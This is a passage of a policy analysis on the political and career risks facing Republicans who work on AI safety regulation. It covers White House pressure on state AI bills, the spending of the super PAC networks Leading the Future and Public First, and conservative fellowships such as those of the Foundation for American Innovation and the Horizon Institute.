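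Fiefia lost his bill, not his career. For someone who entered politics to pass such a law, that may be the more discouraging outcome.

### Pressure on other Republican states

Utah was the first of several Republican states where the White House intervened. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Republican senators in Nebraska and Tennessee had written bills resembling the transparency laws in California and New York. White House officials spoke to lawmakers in both states, and sponsors narrowed both bills to chatbots. Ken Yager, the Tennessee sponsor, told a committee that he had amended his bill after a phone call that morning. He said it no longer regulated a company "simply because they are a frontier developer."

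The amendments removed the part that mattered most to people who work on AI risk. In December 2025 Trump had signed an executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money over their AI laws but made an exception for child safety. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking that promise when it attacked HB 286. The outcome in Tennessee suggests instead that officials could accept rules on children and chatbots but not on catastrophic risk. If so, Republicans can lower their political risk by working on child safety, but only if they leave out the dangers that AI risk policy is mainly about.

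Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that fear of angering the White House was holding back Republican legislators in several states. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill passed the Senate, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to take it up and said he shared the White House's view. AP reported that resistance from the administration had also stalled bills in Louisiana and Missouri. One Republican legislator complained to Axios about "unelected bureaucrats" but would not be named.

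Others were willing to be named. Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in early March to object to the pressure on Utah. One of them, Thad Claggett of Ohio, was rewriting a bill that would deny AI systems legal personhood, and said he would ask for the White House's views only when the bill was ready. Signing as a group made the fifty safer than any of them would have been alone, as it did for the 41 College Republican chairs who signed a letter on clean energy.

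### The case for one national standard

The administration argues that separate state AI rules would burden companies too heavily, which could be true even if AI poses risks. A company offers the same model in every state. If dozens of legislatures set their own rules for testing and reporting, the company has to meet all of them or build everything to the strictest. A large state such as California could then decide AI policy for Utah. David Sacks, the investor who was Trump's adviser on AI, said repeatedly that this patchwork would be too onerous for the industry. Trump's order said that "United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." The administration adds that the United States is competing with China and must not be slowed down.

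In March 2026 the White House published a framework for Congress that would override state laws the administration considered too burdensome but allow some rules on children and copyright. Asked about Nebraska and Tennessee, an official told Axios that the administration wanted to work with partners on a framework "that serves all Americans."

Congress had not passed a national standard, so a state that obeyed the White House in the meantime would have neither its own rules nor federal ones. In July 2025 nearly every Republican senator joined a 99 to 1 vote to strip a freeze on state AI laws from Trump's tax bill. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah said regulation "should be left to the states." He could accept companies building models to compete with China, but not selling sexualized chatbots to children in his state.

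The administration's own position also changed. By June 2026 it was asking companies to let the government examine new models 30 days before release, and it had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest ones, according to Deseret News (2026). It still resisted state rules, but it had accepted that some models were dangerous enough for federal officials to inspect. A Republican aide who had proposed federal testing in February would have seemed much closer to the administration's position by the summer.

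Members of Congress have since tried to combine safety rules with preemption, which would block states from making their own. A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state AI laws for three years. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against it in June. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same computing threshold as HB 286. It would bar states from imposing their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, which were the core of Fiefia's bill. States could still protect minors and, according to Trahan's summary of November 19, keep laws that are more protective. A Republican who wants to work on catastrophic risk can avoid the White House's main complaint against the states by backing a federal bill of this kind.

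### How Leading the Future chooses Republicans

Meanwhile, AI investors had built a way to reward and punish candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors. One arm, American Mission, supports Republicans, and another, Think Big, supports Democrats.

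The network says it supports candidates who want a single national approach to AI regulation, but the Republicans it backed were often running for open or safe seats. Some, including Aaron Flint of Montana and Chris McGowan of Iowa, already had Trump's endorsement when the network promised to help them, according to Fox News. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that many of the network's candidates had no great record on AI.

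Its advertisements often leave AI out. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* describes a strategy, borrowed from the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake, of talking about whatever voters already care about. American Mission spent nearly $750,000 on ads for Chris Gober, a Texas lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC. The ads called him a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs, though his own website did list American dominance in AI among his priorities.

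| Republican | Reported support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gober and three other House candidates in Texas | $1.4 million in the primaries | Each won or reached a runoff |
| Laurie Buckhout, House, North Carolina | More than $500,000 | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Aaron Flint, House, Montana | $590,428 in the general election | Lost in November |
| Darline Graham, Senate, South Carolina | $4.1 million or $4.8 million, depending on the report | Lost in November |
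| Byron Donalds, governor, Florida | More than $2 million | Won |

Of the 48 congressional candidates the network supported, 41 won, according to NDTV Profit. That record is weak evidence of the network's power, because it spent heavily on people who were going to win anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that only 5 percent of the direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races by late October. In close races, money did not protect candidates from a bad year for Republicans. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted twelve competitive races that news organizations had called by the morning after the election, and the side that AI and crypto super PACs supported had lost nine of them.

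Donors also face a risk, because a candidate they support may later oppose them on policy. After the network had advertised for Donalds, he came out in favor of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

The table includes only money spent in support of candidates, so it does not show what happens to a Republican whom the network tries to defeat. The best example of a candidate it opposed is a Democrat, Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Its early ads attacked his former job at Palantir, a company that works for federal immigration enforcement. Bores said he had left over that work. He lost the June primary even though Public First, a rival network with money from the AI company Anthropic, spent about $15 million to help him.

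The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Manhattan Democrats did not reject the policy. But other legislators could see that a sponsor of AI rules had drawn millions of dollars in attacks and lost. The threat is harder to judge when the ads are about an unrelated subject, because a defeat doesn't show what voters think of AI. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said members of both parties were "scared they're going to replicate that model," according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times. He was describing other people's fear, and his group gains if the public thinks the industry is bullying Congress.

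The campaign against Bores also hurt the network's fundraising. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. But Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, and a few hundred thousand dollars can matter in a Republican House primary where hardly anyone knows the candidates.

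### Whose money it is

Leading the Future did not spend against Republicans in Utah's congressional primaries, as far as reports at the time show. Its Democratic arm reserved $450,000 of advertising for Ben McAdams, a former congressman, who won his party's nomination with 52 percent of the vote (Romero, 2026). A committee run by Chris Stewart, the former Utah congressman who co-founded Public First, which opposes Leading the Future, spent nearly $880,000 in about a week to support Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican (Deseret News, 2026).

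Maloy's opponent, Phil Lyman, used the money against her, accusing her of helping Anthropic shape the rules for its own industry. He said, "You don't need to coordinate with someone to know they're buying your steak dinner." Maloy could not have refused the ads, because the law forbids candidates to coordinate with such groups. She had once been Stewart's chief lawyer in Congress, which made the connection look closer. By their June 16 debate, Anthropic was also in open conflict with the Trump administration.

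At that debate Maloy boasted of having "worked hard" against White House proposals to stop states from regulating AI. She was a Republican incumbent facing a primary challenge, and she evidently thought the position would help her. She was vulnerable over her supporters' money, which Lyman could attack without arguing that AI was safe.

Staff and researchers face a similar charge over effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its donors have funded much AI risk policy work. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the fellows were drawing attention to distant catastrophes and to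 rules that would benefit the leading AI companies. Moskovitz has also donated heavily to Democrats, so a conservative employer with no view about AI could still object to the fellowship on partisan grounds.

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, because of his ties to effective altruism. He got the post the next month. But a Democratic administration appointed him, and he was an established scientist, so his success is weak evidence that a 25-year-old with similar ties could get a job in a Republican office.

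A former employer can also become a liability. In October 2025 Sacks publicly accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would favor it. Leading the Future's spokesman has spoken of "extreme ideological gatekeepers." Someone with Anthropic or an effective altruist funder on their résumé would have to explain the connection to people who had heard both remarks.

### Jobs in the administration and at conservative institutions

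The clearest sign that donations and associations can lose someone a post under Trump comes from outside AI. In May 2025 Trump withdrew his nomination of Jared Isaacman, a businessman and astronaut, to run NASA, citing a review of his "prior associations." Isaacman had given money to Democrats. He was also close to Musk, who was then falling out with Trump, so the donations may have been a pretext. Trump nominated him again that November, and the Senate confirmed him. Isaacman was rich and already famous for his space flight, so he could wait six months, but a junior applicant would probably have taken another job.

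Isaacman's case and the attacks on AI funders give conservatives reason to expect trouble, but they do not show how many people have turned down AI risk work because of it. The state legislators whom Axios described as afraid of the White House are closer to direct evidence, but they hold elected office and were worried about their bills. The claim that young staff are deterred in the same way is an inference from how political hiring works. It is reasonable because a White House that will call a Tennessee senator about a single bill may also care about the views of the people it employs.

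Conservative institutions are less hostile than the White House's record suggests. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that has strongly supported Trump, employs Michael Toscano to work on technology and families. When Sacks's side cited national security against HB 286, Toscano pointed out to NPR that Sacks had pushed to loosen limits on selling advanced chips to China. "So they want it both ways," he said. The conservative Washington Examiner published a defense of the bill, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026). A researcher who comes to AI through work on children and families can evidently criticize the administration and keep a job at a conservative institution, though this may be harder for one who comes to it through effective altruism.

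### What Republicans think about AI rules

Republican voters give the White House little support for opposing all AI regulation. In a Quinnipiac poll that AP cited in spring 2026, about six in ten Republicans and nine in ten Democrats wanted more government involvement in AI. Republicans who propose AI rules, unlike those who proposed a carbon tax around 2010, do not first have to convince most of their party that the problem exists.

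Other figures need more caution. Fiefia announced his bill with a claim that 90 percent of Utah voters supported it, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, but sponsors tend to publish polls that make their bills look popular. In the NBC exit poll that November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but many of them may have been thinking of jobs, electricity bills or data centers. A voter who wants "more government involvement" may be thinking of a ban on sexualized chatbots and have no opinion about reporting requirements for a model that could help make a weapon.

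Senior Republicans have taken up the catastrophic risks as well. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models for federal testing. After the Florida House blocked Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill, he called a special legislative session in 2026 that included AI. Hawley and DeSantis have their own voters and donors, so the White House cannot dismiss them.

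Public support does not protect an aide in this way. Six in ten Republicans may agree with a young researcher about AI, but the officials who review the researcher's job applications may not.

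## How organizations have tried to lower those risks in AI policy

Several organizations have tried to protect Republicans who work on AI from these losses. A super PAC can help a legislator who fears a primary challenge, but an aide worried about their reputation needs employers and colleagues who will not hold the work against them.

### Campaign money

Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded Public First in November 2025. It consists of a nonprofit called Public First Action and three super PACs. One supports Republicans, one supports Democrats, and one works with both. Stewart runs the Republican one, Defending Our Values. He told Deseret News that he wants the country to beat China in AI, but that overseeing a military AI project while on the House Intelligence Committee had shown him the risks.

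Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action in February 2026. By the end of June, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the ten days around Alex Bores's defeat, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had not given again. Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards." Legislators who believe him should be less afraid of losing a primary over an AI bill. Their aides benefit only indirectly, by keeping their jobs if the legislator wins.

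The network has spent only a small part of its money on Republicans. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), which tracks federal filings, shows that the Republican PAC spent $7.88 million up to December 1. About $7 million of that supported eight Republicans, led by Carlos De La Cruz of Texas with $1.49 million, and the rest opposed two others. The whole network spent more than $63 million by its own count. It spent $15 million on Bores, a Democrat, about twice the Republican PAC's total.

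In July, Public First Action announced a separate $15 million project for Republicans. It started with more than $7 million in advertising for Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and for Representative Byron Donalds, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Some of the money was for polling conservatives on their attitudes to AI. The group also planned ads for a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter controls on chips and other sensitive technology, and for members who had kept preemption out of the annual defense bill.

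None of the four Republicans in the first ads appears in Defending Our Values' filings, so the nonprofit presumably paid for those ads itself. Hawley does not face voters again until 2030, so ads for him can show other Republicans that supporting AI rules brings rewards, but not that the group can save someone at risk of losing an election.

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported won, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future's candidates won at a higher rate, but many of them were running in safe seats. The two networks also supported some of the same winners. Kevin Hern won the Republican Senate primary in Oklahoma with $808,341 in support from Defending Our Values and $252,902 from Leading the Future's Republican arm, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Both networks also advertised for Donalds.

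Defending Our Values also spent about $857,000 on Scott Singer, a Republican House candidate in Florida who lost to Representative Jared Moskowitz. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Leading the Future had helped Moskowitz in his Democratic primary. They also report that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections, so a Republican in a swing seat could not count on their help in November.

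After the June primaries, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that challenging the AI industry "isn't proving politically toxic." Part of the evidence was the Utah win of Doug Fiefia, who had criticized AI super PAC money during his campaign. The results are encouraging, but they do not test Carson's promise. A test would require an industry super PAC to attack a Republican for supporting AI rules and Public First to defend that candidate successfully. Public First failed in its biggest attempt to rescue a candidate, Bores.

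Another group on the same side, Guardrails Alliance, may have increased the risks for Republicans. The super PAC, founded by Democratic organizers, said in October that it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates backed by Leading the Future. Two were Republicans in competitive House races, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Spending by Democratic organizers against Republican nominees could make AI safety look like a Democratic cause, which would raise the risk for any conservative who works on it.

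The nearest climate precedent is Jay Faison's plan. James Inhofe questioned Faison's loyalty to the party, although Faison said the money was his own. Public First is harder to defend against that criticism, because it also supports Democrats and has taken money from a company that its preferred laws would regulate. However, Faison's group opposed carbon taxes, while Public First supports candidates who favor binding rules on AI companies, so a Republican can accept its help without abandoning such rules.

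### Training and jobs at conservative institutions

The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative technology think tank in Washington, trains people who already work in politics. The first round of its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship lasted six weeks and ended on July 25, 2025, according to an invitation from the foundation. Later rounds last eight weeks. The foundation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* advertised 20 places for summer 2026.

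Applicants need no technical background. The program is open to congressional staff, government employees, think-tank researchers and people in the technology industry, as well as exceptional interns and recent graduates. Fellows keep their jobs and spend two to four hours a week on readings and discussions over lunch or dinner. They also attend a weekend retreat and write a two-page memo with a mentor's help. The foundation pays for meals and the retreat and offers each fellow a $1,500 stipend, for a total of up to $30,000 for 20 fellows.

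This lowers the risk to a young conservative's reputation in two ways. Fellows can learn about AI without leaving a Republican office, and they can list a program on their résumé that Republican employers are unlikely to mistake for a left-wing one. For winter 2027 the foundation renamed the program the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, but still described it as for conservatives. The program's page features Alexei Bulazel, the senior director for cyber policy at the National Security Council, and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir. An aide whose boss asks about the program can mention that a White House official is associated with it.

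The foundation names 38 fellows from the first two rounds. Fifteen worked in Congress, including nine for Republican members such as Hawley, Todd Young of Indiana and Andrew Clyde of Georgia. Six worked for federal agencies or the president's executive office, and three were at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Many probably had these jobs when they applied, since the program is for working professionals, so the list is poor evidence that the fellowship helps people find work. It does show that Republican offices let their staff attend and that the staff are willing to be named.

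The foundation also wants to find people jobs. Its AI team supervises researchers at MATS, a training program in AI safety, and MATS's *FAI AI Team* lists "Conservative / center-right AI talent development and rapid placement" as a possible project for the team. The list also includes outside audits of advanced models, so the foundation's staff work on AI risk as well as on competition with China.

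R Street, the think tank that Eli Lehrer's team started after leaving Heartland, runs a similar program of evening sessions for congressional staff. Its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* advertises sessions on subjects such as elections, energy and public health, which are further from severe AI risk.

Some conservative institutions also offer jobs. In November 2025 the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, announced a three-year, $10 million AI program. America First Policy Institute (2025) said its AI agenda was "in alignment with" the administration's work. Two of the foundation's fellows worked there, one as campaign director for AI. An employee is unlikely to clash with the White House over that agenda, but probably has little freedom to criticize the administration. Michael Toscano has had more freedom at the Institute for Family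 Studies.

On climate, the American Conservation Coalition recruited students and hoped Republican offices would later hire them. The Foundation for American Innovation mostly recruits people those offices have already hired. These recruits have more to lose than students, but they can use what they learn immediately.

### Placements in both parties' offices

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays fellows with expertise in AI and biotechnology to work for up to two years in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) puts the number of current and former fellows at more than 100. Congressional offices with small budgets can get an expert without paying a salary, and newcomers get a way into policy work without party connections.

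In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's interview *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, Horizon's founder said that the group's main role was cultural, because engineers and government hiring managers come from different worlds, and that someone had compared its work to a dating app.

| | Foundation for American Innovation | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Conservatives, mostly with policy jobs in Washington | Technology experts of any political view |
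| Length | Eight weeks, part time | Up to two years |
| Pay | $1,500 stipend | $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows |
| What fellows receive | Classes, mentoring and contacts | A paid job in government or a think tank, with training |

The Horizon salaries come from *Horizon Fellowship*, a summary of the 2026 terms by the grant directory Grantable. Two years at the higher salary cost $226,000 before benefits, enough to pay the stipends of about 150 of the foundation's fellows. But Horizon gives people experience inside government, which the foundation's eight weeks of dinners can't provide.

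By autumn 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Heritage Foundation had also taken Horizon fellows. These placements are the best available evidence that a link to effective altruist money does not automatically exclude someone from conservative offices. They are weaker evidence about what happens after the fellowship, when an office would have to pay the person itself.

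The Examiner reported that many fellows received job offers from their host office or elsewhere in government. Founders Pledge's assessment for donors, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, found that Horizon had placed every fellow and that all who had finished had stayed in policy work or public service. But few had finished by then, and Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers. Neither account compares fellows from Republican offices with those from Democratic ones, or with similar applicants whom Horizon turned down.

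republicEn created work for conservatives inside climate organizations, and its former staff mostly stayed in that field. Horizon puts people in the offices whose opinion they may be worried about. If a fellow does good work for a Republican senator, the senator's staff can vouch for them to other Republicans, which a climate group could not do.

### Signing together

State legislators have tried to protect each other at almost no cost. On June 16, 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states signed the letter against the Great American AI Act's three-year freeze on state AI laws. They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court to strike down state measures," according to Broadband Breakfast.

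White House officials could persuade one Tennessee senator to rewrite his bill with a phone call, but would find it harder to pressure 203 signers. The letter gives a bill's sponsor much less protection. Fifty Republican legislators supported Fiefia in March 2026, when they wrote to Trump about Utah, and his bill still died. The March letter may also reassure other conservatives more than the June one, because every signer was a Republican, so the party's leaders could not dismiss it as a Democratic project.

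The 203 signers were fewer than 3 percent of the country's state legislators, so the letter does not show that most of their colleagues felt safe enough to sign. It also did not end the push for preemption, which continued in the FRONTIER Act.

Future Caucus, a nonprofit network of younger lawmakers, has a National Task Force on State AI Policy with one chair from each party, Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Democratic representative from Vermont. In October 2025, Fiefia told Pluribus News that worry about a patchwork of state laws was why legislators were working together, according to Broadband Breakfast. If legislators in different states agree on similar bills, sponsors gain allies and companies have less reason to complain about following fifty sets of rules, which could weaken the administration's main objection.

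The Climate Solutions Caucus also paired Republicans with Democrats, but most of its Republicans did little more than join. The signers of the June letter went further by opposing a specific provision. They also had an advantage over Republicans who supported a carbon tax, because they were defending their own legislatures' power to make laws, a cause conservatives already favored.

### Leading with children, states or China

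Conservative groups usually introduce AI through a subject their audience already cares about. The Alliance for a Better Future, which grew out of campaigns to protect children online, began work in March 2026 with a video of parents who said chatbots had harmed their children. Its policy council has representatives from nine organizations, including Heritage and the Institute for Family Studies. The group planned to spend at least $10 million that year, according to its *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026).

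This mainly protects a person's standing. A Republican who wants to stop chatbots from harming children does not have to defend predictions about machines escaping human control, and has parents and churches as allies. The alliance said its own polling showed that siding with big technology companies was "politically toxic" and that 83 percent of likely voters were concerned about the development of AI. It had an obvious interest in those results, and voters can be concerned about AI without having thought about catastrophic risks.

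Concern about China also gives organizations a way to work with Republicans on AI policy. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not tell the Examiner whether the fellow had worked on it. Chip controls are relevant to severe risk because they could keep China's military from building dangerous systems. But they do not require any American company to test its models, and opponents of safety rules cite competition with China as a reason to avoid such requirements.

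In the foundation's fellowship, the "Safety & Family" session is about children, and other sessions cover China, energy and jobs. No session title mentions losing control of an AI system, though the general overview or the security session may cover it. A fellow could plausibly finish well prepared to work on chips or chatbots but know little about the risks that most concern AI safety researchers.

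This approach helps if it leads more people to work on severe risks than it diverts from them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten conservatives would work on severe risks anyway, and that a campaign about children attracts 100 others but draws away five of the ten. The field gains 15 people if 20 of the 100 later take up severe risks, but loses three if only two do. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which outcome is more likely.

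The evidence so far is mixed. White House pressure reduced the Nebraska and Tennessee bills to rules on chatbots. By contrast, Stewart named "privacy, protecting children and testing models before they're released" as his three aims. Representative Celeste Maloy, whom his super PAC supported, has introduced a bill about evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Toscano moved from issues of technology and families to defending a bill on catastrophic harm.

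The American Conservation Coalition made a similar choice when it stopped supporting a carbon price and talked about conservation instead. Protecting parks or bees does little to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. In AI policy, protecting children overlaps more with reducing severe risk, because the same law can require testing, incident reports and whistleblower protections whether the harm is to one child or to thousands of people. Fiefia's bill did much of this. But legislators can also write a chatbot law that does nothing about severe risk, and the White House has given them a reason to.

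### Who pays

Amy Curtis (2026), in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*, told readers of the conservative site Townhall that the left was behind much of the right's opposition to AI. Critics also said the left was behind republicEn and the American Conservation Coalition. If conservatives believe such claims, each of these methods can backfire, because a group meant to prove a person's loyalty becomes evidence of disloyalty.

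The charge has some basis for Horizon. Open Philanthropy helped create the fellowship program and provided its first $2.9 million. Good Ventures, another organization run by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million in 2023. After Politico's report that year, the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, described Open Philanthropy as backed by a "left-wing billionaire." Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised a different objection in the Examiner. He thinks fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funders have a stake, regardless of party.

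Horizon told the Examiner that it takes no policy positions, has donors of many political views and does not screen applicants for ideology. It said the host organization decides what each fellow works on. Some fellows have published criticism of the catastrophic predictions popular among effective altruists, which supports the claim about screening. Horizon's reply does not fully answer Stretton, because a funder can influence policy just by paying for more people who know and care about a subject. But the senator or committee chair still chooses the fellow and can ignore the fellow's advice.

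Public First has to explain its corporate funding, since Anthropic's $20 million was about a quarter of what the group said it had raised by June. The nonprofit does not have to disclose its donors, and most of its other backers are not public, according to Molly White's site Citation Needed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the group's bipartisan super PAC, and Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic, gave $100,000 to Defending Our Values, another of its super PACs.

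Stewart replies that the group wants reasonable guidelines that most Americans also want. He told Deseret News that regulating AI was "an 80/20 issue" and "not particularly partisan." Laws like Fiefia's would also apply to Anthropic and exempt small competitors from most duties, so it is harder to argue that the company wants them in order to keep start-ups out. Still, Anthropic already does much of the testing and reporting such laws require, so the laws might cost its large rivals more. Publishing the other donors' names would help people judge how much the group depends on Anthropic.

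The other side also has a problem with secrecy about money. Meta gave $65 million to two super PACs of its own, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* examined the Digital First Project, led by Nathan Leamer, who also runs the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future. The project is legally part of another nonprofit. That nonprofit paid most of its money in 2022 and 2023 to the Republican consulting firm linked to its founder. This does not excuse secrecy at Public First, but Republicans who dislike hidden money have reason to distrust both networks.

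Climate groups faced a simpler version of the accusation, because the liberal foundations that supported them did not sell energy. The American Conservation Coalition could show its independence by opposing a carbon tax while holding a grant from a liberal foundation. Public First could do the same by supporting a rule that Anthropic opposed.

An individual fellow can do little about this except explain it to employers, and some employers accept the explanation. Banks, a close Trump ally, had a Horizon fellow in his Senate office in 2025, well after Politico had publicized who funded the program.
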